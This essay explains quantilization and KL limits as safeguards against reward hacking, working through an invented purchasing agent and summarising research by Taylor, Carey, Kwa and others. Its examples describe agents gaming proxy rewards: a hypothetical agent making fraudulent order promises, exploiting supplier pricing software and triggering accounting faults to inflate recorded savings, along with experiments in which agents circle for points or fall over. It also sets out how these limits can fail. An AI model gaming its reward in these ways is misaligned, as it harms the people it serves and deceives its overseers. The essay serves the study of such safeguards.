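# Why limits set relative to a base policy, such as quantilization and KL limits, permit more harm as the base policy improves

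## What it means to limit a system relative to a base policy

A relative limit restricts how far an AI system's behaviour may depart from a more familiar behaviour, called the base policy (papers often call it the reference policy). The base policy assigns a probability to each action the system might take. It may come from records of how people did the same job, or from a language model that has so far only been trained to predict text. The system may do better than the base policy at a task, but only by shifting probability among actions the base policy might already take, and only by a limited amount.

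The two best-known limits of this kind are quantilization, a proposal from theoretical work on AI safety, and the KL limit, which developers of language models use in training. Both cap how far a system can move from the base policy. The harm possible within that cap depends on the base policy, so the same limit can permit much larger effects once the base policy becomes more capable. But a better base policy can also make the same limit safer.

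### A purchasing agent and its score

Suppose a company uses a software agent to buy its supplies. The agent takes requests for chairs or printer paper, finds suppliers, negotiates and places orders, and the company scores it on money saved against list price. This score is the agent's proxy reward, a measure that its designers tell it to raise but that only approximates what they want. The company also wants chairs that hold a person's weight and suppliers who will still do business with it next year, but the score includes neither. An action's hidden cost is the harm it causes that the proxy reward does not count.

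An agent that maximizes money saved, and has enough options, will tend to choose actions that save money by creating hidden costs. For example, if a supplier offers a rebate to customers who commit to large future orders, the agent can raise its score by committing the company to orders it will never place, because the rebate is real money.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways the designers did not want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives some well-known cases. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners scored more by circling over a single boost than by finishing the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. Nothing was at stake in these cases, but the purchasing agent can spend a company's money and sign on its behalf.

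Relative limits are an attempt to guard against harms missing from the score without having to list them. Designers could add the missing harms to the score, but the list is long, and they tend to learn what they left out by watching an agent exploit the omission.

### Two limits on the same order

In this example, a company is placing one order of office chairs. The base policy is how its human buyers normally act, and they do one of five things. The last three columns give the probability of each action under the base policy and under each of the two limits. All the figures are invented.

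| Action | Money saved | Hidden cost | Base policy | Quantile limit, q = 0.1 | KL limit, 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the usual supplier's list price | $0 | none | 40% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Ask the usual supplier for a discount | $1,000 | none | 30% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Take bids from approved suppliers | $2,000 | none | 24% | 40% | 32.4% |
| Buy from a seller nobody has checked | $3,000 | chairs may be faulty | 5% | 50% | 18.3% |
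| Promise false future orders for a rebate | $5,000 | fraud, perhaps a lawsuit | 1% | 10% | 27.1% |

A quantile limit, written q, requires a system to choose at random among the best fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward. A system that follows this rule is called a quantilizer. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer starts with the action that saves the most and adds the next best until the actions make up 10% of the base policy's probability. The false promise accounts for one percentage point, the unchecked seller for five, and the bids for the remaining four. The quantilizer then multiplies these probabilities by ten so that they total 100%. Average savings rise from $980 to $2,800 an order.

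The tenfold scaling also restrains the system, since no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the human buyers. In general, a quantile limit caps the ratio of new to old probability at 1/q, so a smaller q is a looser limit. Any limit on that ratio is a probability-ratio cap, however a designer enforces it.

A KL limit instead caps the KL divergence (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). This is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its base probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. In the last column, the false promise is 27 times as likely as under the base policy and now happens 27% of the time. The logarithm of 27 is about 3.3, so the false promise contributes about 0.89 nats. The other four rows,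 two of which make negative contributions, bring the total to one nat.

To get the policy that saves the most money within a given KL distance of the base policy, we multiply each action's base probability by exp(money saved / β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the base policy. In the table, β is $1,000 per nat.

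Average savings are nearly the same in the two columns ($2,800 and $2,700), but the fraud happens in a tenth of orders under quantilization and more than a quarter under the KL limit. The KL limit restricts only an average of the log ratios, so it can allow a large increase in one rare action that quantilization's cap on every ratio would prevent.

At q = 1 or a KL limit of zero nats, the agent follows the base policy and buys chairs exactly as the human buyers do. Loosening either limit moves the agent toward pure maximization, which it reaches in this example at q = 0.01 or 4.6 nats, where every order involves the false promise. Even then, neither limit lets the agent take an action to which the base policy gives zero probability. A quantilizer multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q, so a probability of zero stays zero, and the KL divergence of a policy that takes such an action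 is infinite.

Best-of-n behaves much like a quantilizer and takes little compute. It draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With ten draws, it picks the false promise in about 9.6% of orders, close to the 10% under the quantile limit.

### Where the limits came from

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appears, dates her first post about it to 28 September 2015. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, followed at a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and is listed on the workshop's page, *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The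 abstract gives an example similar to the purchasing agent, a system tasked with making money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer built on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score favours good results that people might not have found, while the human distribution keeps the system close to what people ordinarily do.

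Quantilization remains mostly theoretical. LessWrong describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build, though this perhaps understates how practical it is now that large generative models exist. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. For the purchasing agent, that would mean sampling from a model of human buyers, conditioned to produce orders like their best ones.

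KL limits came from engineering. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) traces them to a branch of control theory, with work by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen and colleagues in 2012, in which an agent maximizes reward minus a penalty for diverging from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues started with a neural network trained to predict the next note of a melody, but its tunes wandered. So they rewarded it for following rules of music theory and penalized it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network. They added the penalty partly because hand-made rewards, they wrote, often cannot be fully trusted.

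In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. The KL penalty kept the text varied and coherent, and kept the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's predictions were valid.

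They found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the base policy. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance, which was 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000, far more than it takes to maximize outright in the chair example. But how tightly a given number of nats limits a system depends on the base distribution. Ten nats can still be a real restraint for a passage of about two dozen tokens (words or pieces of words), because any particular passage that long is so improbable under the base policy.

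In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimizing against a reward model first improved the summaries, then made them worse as the policy moved too far from the starting model, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a similar pattern, using a "gold" reward model to stand in for true preferences. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping the training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but it suggests that the protection came from staying close to the starting model, and that the penalty was one way to do so.

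The penalty is still standard when developers tune language models on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the typical remedy for policies that exploit errors in the reward model. Its use is less settled in training for long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that researchers on several recent projects argue for dropping it. The paper's own recipe keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent copy of the model in training, so the limit is measured from a policy that changes as the model trains.

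### Why nobody has to list the harms

The human buyers in the example rarely defraud suppliers. A relative limit uses that rarity to restrict the system, so the company needn't foresee the particular fraud or write a rule against it. Carey states the underlying assumption as a requirement on the teacher, whose demonstrations must show any required behaviour that the designers leave out of the score. If they do, a quantile limit guarantees that the system's expected harm that the score doesn't measure is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

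*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the same idea with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. But picking the apple that scores highest on a flawed test might select the rotten one every time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) named their paper, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, after this principle. They regard KL limits as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe, because outcomes that are very unlikely under the base policy stay very unlikely. (The jump from 1% to 27% suggests that how unlikely they must be has to be calculated.) But they distinguish a trusted policy, which people have reason to believe avoids the bad outcomes in question, from a base policy, which is whatever the limit is measured from. In language models, the base policy is usually a learned imitation of people.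 The limit is only as good a safeguard as the policy it is measured from.

### The same distance from a different starting point

Now suppose the company keeps the quantile limit at 0.1 but changes the base policy from its human buyers to a model pretrained on contracts, procurement records and a lot of software.

Suppose the new base policy can do something no buyer on the staff could, such as finding a flaw in a supplier's pricing software and ordering the chairs for a cent each. If the base policy does this 1% of the time, the quantilizer may do it 10% of the time. The damage represented by the bottom row is then much greater, even though every probability in the quantile column can stay the same and an auditor who checked only the distance from the base policy would find no change.

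A KL penalty with a fixed β can do worse, because the distance from the base policy may grow. Suppose the best action saves $10,000 instead of $5,000 and everything else in the table stays the same, including the penalty of $1,000 per nat. The agent now takes that action in about 98% of orders, and the distance rises from one nat to 4.4. Holding the distance at one nat would prevent that jump, but it wouldn't limit the damage the action can do.

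Suppose instead that the new model is better behaved than the human buyers, and makes false promises in one order out of a thousand where they did so in one out of a hundred. The same quantile limit is now safer, because it allows fraud in at most 1% of orders, down from 10%.

An improved base policy may be able to do more damage when it acts harmfully, but it may also act harmfully less often. These changes push its expected harm in opposite directions, and a relative limit permits a multiple of the resulting expected harm. We can't tell from a higher benchmark score which change was larger.

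One response is an indexed limit, a relative limit that tightens by a stated rule as the base policy's measured capability or risk rises. For instance, the company might decide to double q each time it measures a doubling in the expected hidden cost of the base policy's orders. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve the largest permitted multiple, from ten to five. Such a rule needs a measurement that somebody trusts, and it gives up some of the savings that made the stronger model attractive.

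An absolute ceiling limits resources or effects without reference to a base policy. For example, the agent may spend at most $20,000 a day, or the expected harm from its orders may not exceed $500 a month. These figures stay the same when the model improves. The spending cap takes much less knowledge to enforce. A payment system can apply it without any information about fraud or faulty chairs, but the cap on expected harm requires someone to decide which harms count and estimate them, work that relative limits let designers avoid.

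## Work out what a quantile limit guarantees

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm, meaning harm its score doesn't count, is at most 1/q times its base policy's. This guarantee follows from the definition of a quantilizer in a few lines, but it assumes that actions have no hidden benefits. If they do, the guarantee gets weaker or disappears.

### From the definition to the bound

Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and let U(a) be that action's proxy reward. With the actions ranked by U, the quantilizer takes each one with probability Q(a), as follows:

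- Every action wholly inside the top fraction q gets D(a)/q.
- The action at the boundary (taking bids, in the chair example) gets whatever probability is left.
- Every action below the boundary gets zero.

The boundary action never gets more than D(a)/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose it is never negative. We can then multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

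Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. As MIRI summarizes Taylor's result, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times its base policy's when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The function c could stand for fraud, faulty chairs or a harm that nobody at the company has thought of.

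Suppose a false promise of future orders costs the company an average of $40,000 in legal trouble, and buying from an unchecked seller costs $500 in broken chairs. The human buyers make a false promise in 1% of orders and buy from an unchecked seller in 5%, so their expected hidden cost is $400 + $25 = $425 an order.

| Quantile limit | Average savings | Expected hidden cost | Most the bound allows | Savings minus hidden cost |
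|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (the human buyers) | $980 | $425 | $425 | $555 |
| q = 0.6 | $1,633 | $708 | $708 | $925 |
| q = 0.1 | $2,800 | $4,250 | $4,250 | −$1,450 |
| q = 0.01 | $5,000 | $40,000 | $42,500 | −$35,000 |

At q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected harm equals the bound, because both harmful actions lie inside the top tenth and become ten times as likely. At q = 0.01 the false promise is still in the top hundredth but the unchecked seller is not, so the expected harm is slightly below the bound.

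The last column shows that the bound gives little information about whether the system is worth running. With q = 0.1, the company loses money on the average order while its reported savings nearly triple. The best limit here is q = 0.6, which only stops the agent from paying list price. If the company had lost money even at the best q, it would have done better to buy nothing.

The bound also helps answer an old objection to agents that aim for "good enough" instead of the best. Such an agent might build or hire a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI notes that this isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If human buyers hand an order to an unrestricted maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000.

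### Choosing q badly

A quantilizer does well when many fairly ordinary actions score nearly as high as the harmful ones. The boat race from the previous section may be such a case. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues point out that going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning the race. They speculate that a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose at random from a large range of winning strategies.

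Elsewhere, if q is too large, most of the remaining actions are mediocre, and the system hardly improves on the base policy. If q is too small, only harmful actions remain, as at q = 0.01 in the table. For some tasks no value of q works, because every action with a high proxy reward also has a high hidden cost. The proxy itself is then a bad measure, and selecting on it less strongly won't help much.

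An alternative is to admit every action whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, however common or rare those actions are. This excludes mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the chair example, admitting anything that saves at least $3,000 leaves only the unchecked seller and the false promise. If the agent chooses between them in proportion to their base probabilities, it commits fraud in one order in six. The designer also no longer sets the cap on the probability ratio directly. Here the cap is 1/0.06, or about 17, because 6% of the base policy's actions pass the threshold.

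### Why no other rule earns more under the same bound

Taylor proved that no other rule would give a company the same protection and higher savings.

Suppose that, for every cost function, a policy P has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of the base policy D. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action a and 0 to every other action. Under that function, a policy's expected cost is its probability of taking a, so P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so a policy that satisfies the bound for all possible hidden costs must obey the probability-ratio cap for all actions.

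A policy collects the most proxy reward under those caps by giving the best action all the probability its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is exactly what a quantilizer does. Any policy with a lower average reward gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, so it could gain by moving probability from the worse action to the better one.

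Best-of-n has a similar bound. It can choose an action only if that action appears in at least one of the n draws, which has probability at most n × D(a), so the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base policy's. But best-of-n gains somewhat less under the same cap. With ten draws, the purchasing agent saves about $2,620 an order, compared with $2,800 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

### Why a weighted sum doesn't give the same protection

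The agent could instead score each action on both reward and likelihood and take the one with the highest total. For example, the score could be the money saved plus $1,000 times the logarithm of the action's base probability. Taking bids then scores $573 and making the false promise scores $395, so the agent always takes bids, which seems fine.

If we lower the weight on likelihood from $1,000 to $900, though, the false promise scores higher, $855 to $716, and the agent commits fraud on every order. The agent switches at a weight of about $944. Above or below that weight, it takes a single action a with probability one, so the ratio of its probability to the base policy's is 1/D(a), which is about 4 for the bids and 100 for the false promise.

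The ratio gets much larger when we describe actions in more detail. "Taking bids" covers millions of emails, each with a tiny probability under the base policy. An agent that always sends the one email with the best total multiplies that email's probability many millions of times, and the cost bound grows by the same factor. Carey points out that if actions vary continuously, like the force on a robot's joint, each exact action has a base probability of zero, and a rule that always picks one has no lower limit on its performance. Every published method Carey knew of in 2019 for combining imitation with reinforcement learning was a variation on a weighted sum.

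The KL-limited agent in the previous section avoids this problem because its penalty applies to the divergence of the whole policy, so it spreads its choices over several actions.

### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

So far we have assumed that hidden effects can only be harmful. But a company may also get benefits that its score leaves out, such as a supplier's goodwill, and these change which strategy has the best guarantee.

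Carey works this out in what the paper calls a robust reward problem. The true value of an action is its proxy reward plus a hidden effect, which may be positive or negative. The designers don't know the hidden effect of each action, only that the average over the base policy's actions is at least −k. The aim is to find the strategy with the best worst case over all the hidden effects that meet this condition.

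The best of the three strategies depends on how good or bad the hidden effect of a single action can be. In the table, b is the largest possible hidden benefit and m the largest possible hidden loss.

| Hidden effect of one action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| At most +b, with no limit on harm | Quantilization, for a suitable q | Quantilizer's average proxy reward − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
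| At least −m, with no limit on benefit | Maximization or imitation, whichever is better | Highest proxy reward − m, or base policy's average proxy reward − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | Base policy's average proxy reward − k |

The first row is Taylor's case, extended to allow for benefits. When b is zero, the guarantee is the one we already derived. A positive b adds a term, because benefits may be offsetting some of the base policy's harms and making its average look mild. With q = 0.1, each dollar of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine dollars.

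In the second row, the loss from any one action is limited. Suppose an insurer ensures that no order costs the company more than $1,000 in hidden losses. An agent that maximizes savings then nets at least $4,000 an order, while imitating the buyers guarantees $555. If the largest loss is $40,000, maximization guarantees only −$35,000, and imitation has a much better guarantee. A quantilizer with q between zero and one never guarantees more than the better of these two policies. An absolute limit on losses, if it holds, can therefore remove the reason to quantilize.

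If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial an action can be, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. Any other policy makes at least one action more likely and another less likely. If the first action causes a huge harm and the second a huge benefit, sized so that they cancel on average under the base policy, the new policy gets more of the harm and less of the benefit. Scaling both up makes its loss as large as we like.

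### Harms that the base policy's benefits used to cancel

This can happen in a purchasing department. Suppose that paying list price keeps a good supplier in business, which is worth $1,000 to the company each time. The human buyers pay list price in 40% of orders, so the average benefit is $400 an order. Their hidden costs still average $425 an order. An auditor who looks only at the net effect finds a loss of $25 an order, which seems negligible, and might conclude that q = 0.1 can't raise the average loss above $250 an order.

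But the quantilizer never pays list price, so it loses the whole $400 benefit. It also multiplies the $425 in costs by ten, which makes its net hidden loss $4,250 an order, 170 times the buyers' loss. Taylor's bound still holds for the $425, because those costs are non-negative, but it doesn't hold for the net figure.

Taylor had a more general version of this worry. Ordinary actions may have very large consequences through long chains of cause and effect, and the good and bad consequences may roughly cancel across everything people do. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm without keeping the benefit. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor found, along with poor behaviour in repeated games, where the ratio can multiply with each choice.

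How much this matters depends on whether the proxy reward separates the harms from the benefits. If remote consequences are unrelated to money saved, the top tenth of actions has the same average consequences as the rest, and the harms and benefits still cancel. In the purchasing example they stop cancelling because the benefit comes from spending money, which lowers an action's score. This seems fairly common, since many of the good things companies do outside their targets reduce their performance on those targets. A designer can protect against it by auditing gross harms, without subtracting the benefits.

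### What happened in experiments

In the first tests, Everitt and colleagues put agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. One, two or four other tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Their quantilizer used the threshold design described above and chose with equal probability among the tiles that passed the threshold, so there was no human base policy.

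Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, went to the fake tile and stayed there. With four good tiles on the grid, its average true reward was about 0.01. The quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 across 100 runs, depending on the threshold. An agent that picked one of the five high-scoring tiles at random and never left it would get close to that, 0.72. Random choice also fits the large spread between runs (a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.39), since an agent that settles on the fake tile earns nothing for the rest of the run, which a guarantee about averages doesn't prevent.

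With only one good tile, the averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, so the method needed good alternatives to choose from. Randomness alone was not enough either, since a softmax agent, which favours actions with higher estimated value but sometimes takes others, never averaged more than 0.11. An agent that randomizes over its movements will keep ending up at the fake tile if many routes lead there, whereas the quantilizer randomized over destinations.

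Carey moved to harder tasks and used human demonstrations as the base policy. In each of three simulated environments, the agent's proxy reward differed from what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly. The proxy reward was how far right the car was, and there were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy reward was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, and there were 3,835 demonstrations.
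- In Video Pinball, the proxy reward was the game's own score, with a hidden cost for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. The paper's methods description gives q values from 0.125 to 0.5, but it plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

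The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents in all three environments, because those agents got high proxy rewards by gaming them. The hopper trained to lean forward, for instance, did so and fell over. The results against plain imitation were mixed. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in Hopper, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only if imitation is not counted as a baseline.

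Video Pinball was the only environment in which the theory offered a guarantee, because the hidden effect there could never be positive. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where there was no guarantee. Carey attributes this to the top-ranked Hopper demonstrations actually being better, since people who leaned forward more also tended to hop further. The guarantee also holds only for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks approximated one from a sample of demonstrations. In Video Pinball, the top 1% of 380 games gave the network only about four games to learn from.

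The closest later experiments test relatives of quantilization on language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-n and a variant in which the number of draws is random. As selection gets stronger, true reward can keep rising, fall from the start, dip and then recover, or rise to a peak and then fall. The chair example follows the last pattern, with its peak at q = 0.6. The paper develops methods for finding the peak and stopping there.

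*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes best-of-n selection pessimistic by using a second network to lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. With up to 512 answers drawn from a small Llama model, a suitable blend of reward and familiarity did better than either alone at most sample sizes. At 512 draws, the ratio cap by itself would allow up to 512 times the base policy's expected hidden cost, so most of the protection has to come from something other than the cap.

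*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also predicts that limiting how much an agent optimizes would not be worth its drawbacks as a safeguard, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where more planning would do no harm. The experiments above do not settle whether this prediction is correct.

### The figure that q doesn't supply

In the chair example, the company could work out its exposure because we assumed the human buyers' hidden cost was $425 an order. Neither the definition of a quantilizer nor Taylor's proof gives that number. With q = 0.1, the bound is $40 if the base policy's expected hidden cost is $4, and $40 million if that cost is $4 million.

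The hidden cost is hard to measure when harms are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of the buyers' past orders and finds no fraud. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then commit fraud in 3% of orders, which at $40,000 per fraud averages $1,200 an order. The audit also covers only those buyers, so the company has to measure the hidden cost again if it replaces them with a more capable base policy.

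## Work out what a KL limit guarantees

A quantile limit caps expected hidden harm at a fixed multiple of the base policy's, but a KL limit doesn't. A KL limit bounds how likely any one event can become, but this bound is loose for rare events. It limits expected harm only if very large harms are extremely rare under the base policy.

### A calculation with two actions

Suppose we sort the human buyers' orders into fraudulent ones (1%) and honest ones (99%), and a new policy commits fraud in 10% of orders. To get the KL divergence, we multiply each new probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the old one, and add:

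0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats

Fraud is ten times as common, yet the distance is only about a seventh of a nat, because nine orders in ten are still honest and the probability of an honest order has barely changed. With more actions the sum has more terms. For a new policy P and a base policy D:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a))

KL divergence and the largest probability ratio can rank two policies differently by how far they have moved from the base policy. In the chair example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 1.59 nats from the human buyers, further than the KL-limited agent at one nat, even though the quantilizer commits less fraud. A KL limit implies no useful cap on the ratio for a rare action, although a cap of ten on every ratio implies a KL limit of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, because KL divergence is the average log ratio and can't exceed the largest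 one.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Designers often don't set a KL budget. They subtract β times the KL divergence from the average proxy reward and maximize the result. The best policy then has the form we used in the chair example:

P*(a) = D(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, we can substitute P* into the objective and rearrange:

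average reward − β KL(P‖D) = β ln Z − β KL(P‖P*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P equals P*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks of correctness, but that practical training algorithms only approximate it.

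A KL penalty guarantees that the optimal policy gains at least β in proxy reward per nat of KL divergence from the base policy, since otherwise it could do better by copying the base policy. In the chair example, no policy can raise average savings by more than $4,020 (from $980 to $5,000), so with β at $1,000 per nat the divergence can't exceed 4.02 nats. If there is no limit on the possible gain, the penalty doesn't guarantee any limit on the divergence.

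With a fixed KL budget, the distance from the base policy stays the same and β adjusts. If the best action saved $10,000, staying at one nat would require a β of about $2,250, and the agent would choose that action in 34% of orders instead of the 98% we found with β unchanged.

### How likely one event can become

A company usually cares about a kind of event, such as fraud, that many different actions can bring about. Let b be the event's probability under the base policy and p its probability under the new one. The total KL divergence is the divergence between these two-way splits, plus the average divergence within each side of the split. The second part can't be negative, so a budget of K nats requires

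p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ K

With b at 1% and K at one nat, p can be as high as 36%. The agent in the chair example reaches only 27% because it also uses part of its one-nat limit to move from list prices to better options.

Making the event certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/b) nats, which is 13.8 nats for an event with a base probability of one in a million. The next table gives the highest probability such an event can reach under smaller KL limits. For comparison, the last column shows the same maximum under a probability-ratio cap of e^K.

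| KL budget K | Under the KL limit | Under a ratio cap of e^K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

As the first row shows, even a limit of a tenth of a nat lets an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy happen more than once in a hundred tries. The average log ratio stays low because the new policy can follow the base policy almost exactly in the other 99 cases.

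The probability that a KL limit permits also falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the base policy. It is at most (K + 0.69)/ln(1/b), and the logarithm changes slowly with b. If the base probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, a 10-nat budget still permits a probability of 52%, while the probability permitted by the ratio cap falls a thousandfold, to 0.0022%.

We can bound expected harm by reusing the algebra of the KL penalty, with hidden cost c in place of proxy reward. For any positive β,

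expected hidden cost ≤ βK + β ln(Σ D(a) exp(c(a)/β))

In the chair example with one nat, the best choice of β gives a bound of about $14,300 an order, 34 times the human buyers' $425. The KL-limited agent's actual cost is about $10,900 an order, compared with the quantilizer's $4,250. Because the cost appears inside an exponential, a small chance of a very large harm can make the bound enormous or infinite.

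### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many answers we draw, best-of-n can do no more than always give the better one, so it is never more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws, as with long passages of text. In the chair example, which has only five actions, best-of-ten is 1.26 nats from the human buyers and the formula gives 1.40.

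Best-of-n is much safer than its KL figure suggests, because it makes no outcome more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. The KL formula reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 draws. With that many draws, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy happens at most 6% of the time, whereas a 10-nat KL limit alone permits up to 76%.

The effect of a given number of nats depends on the optimization method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that reinforcement learning typically uses much more KL than best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning both improved and damaged true performance more slowly per nat than best-of-n did. A limit tested with one method shouldn't simply be reused for another.

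### Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely, however tight it is. The paper treats the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies get no more true value than the base policy but arbitrarily high proxy reward, at arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

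Suppose that faults in the company's accounting software sometimes inflate the savings it records, and that under the base policy the chance of a recorded saving above t thousand dollars is 1/t³. An agent that learns to trigger these faults could record a saving of more than $1 million on 1% of orders. This would raise its average score by at least $10,000, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. If it instead recorded a saving of more than $1 billion on one order out of 100,000, its average score would still rise by at least $10,000, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats.

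Making an event more likely adds a KL divergence, in nats, of roughly the event's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. With heavy tails, an agent that targets an error a thousand times larger can trigger it a thousandth as often for the same gain in the average, while the logarithm only roughly doubles. With light tails, the logarithm grows as fast as the error does, so targeting larger errors no longer reduces the KL divergence. If the chance of a recorded saving above t thousand dollars were e^(−t), adding $10,000 to the average would require at least 7.6 nats.

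The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is somewhat misleading. If true value is light-tailed, it stays close to the base policy's when the KL divergence is near zero, so the company gets about what its human buyers gave it, along with some absurd accounts. A heavy-tailed hidden cost is more worrying, because the same theorem then applies to the cost, and some policies within any positive KL budget have unlimited expected harm. Whether training would find such a policy depends on whether the proxy reward favours it.

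Kwa and colleagues also offer some arguments, though only informal ones, about whether a penalty or a budget is worse. With a budget, they think the true value probably ends up near the base policy's. Once an agent gets most of its score from rare, extreme errors, it loses little by doing its ordinary work less well, and it can use the nats this saves on the errors. With a penalty, the reward and the distance from the base policy may both grow without limit, and true value might grow with them.

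A quantile limit with a fixed q lets the average of a non-negative proxy reward rise by at most a factor of 1/q. But tightening the selection can fail to increase true value. Kwa and colleagues show that if we keep only actions above an ever higher proxy score, and the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the remaining actions falls back to the base policy's average.

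### When a KL limit works

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then we can raise true value as far as we like by weakening the KL penalty. In this case, a KL penalty with a well-chosen β works as intended.

Independence is a strong condition, and obvious ways to relax it fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre actions have any error. The highest scores then belong to mediocre actions with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores picks those actions.

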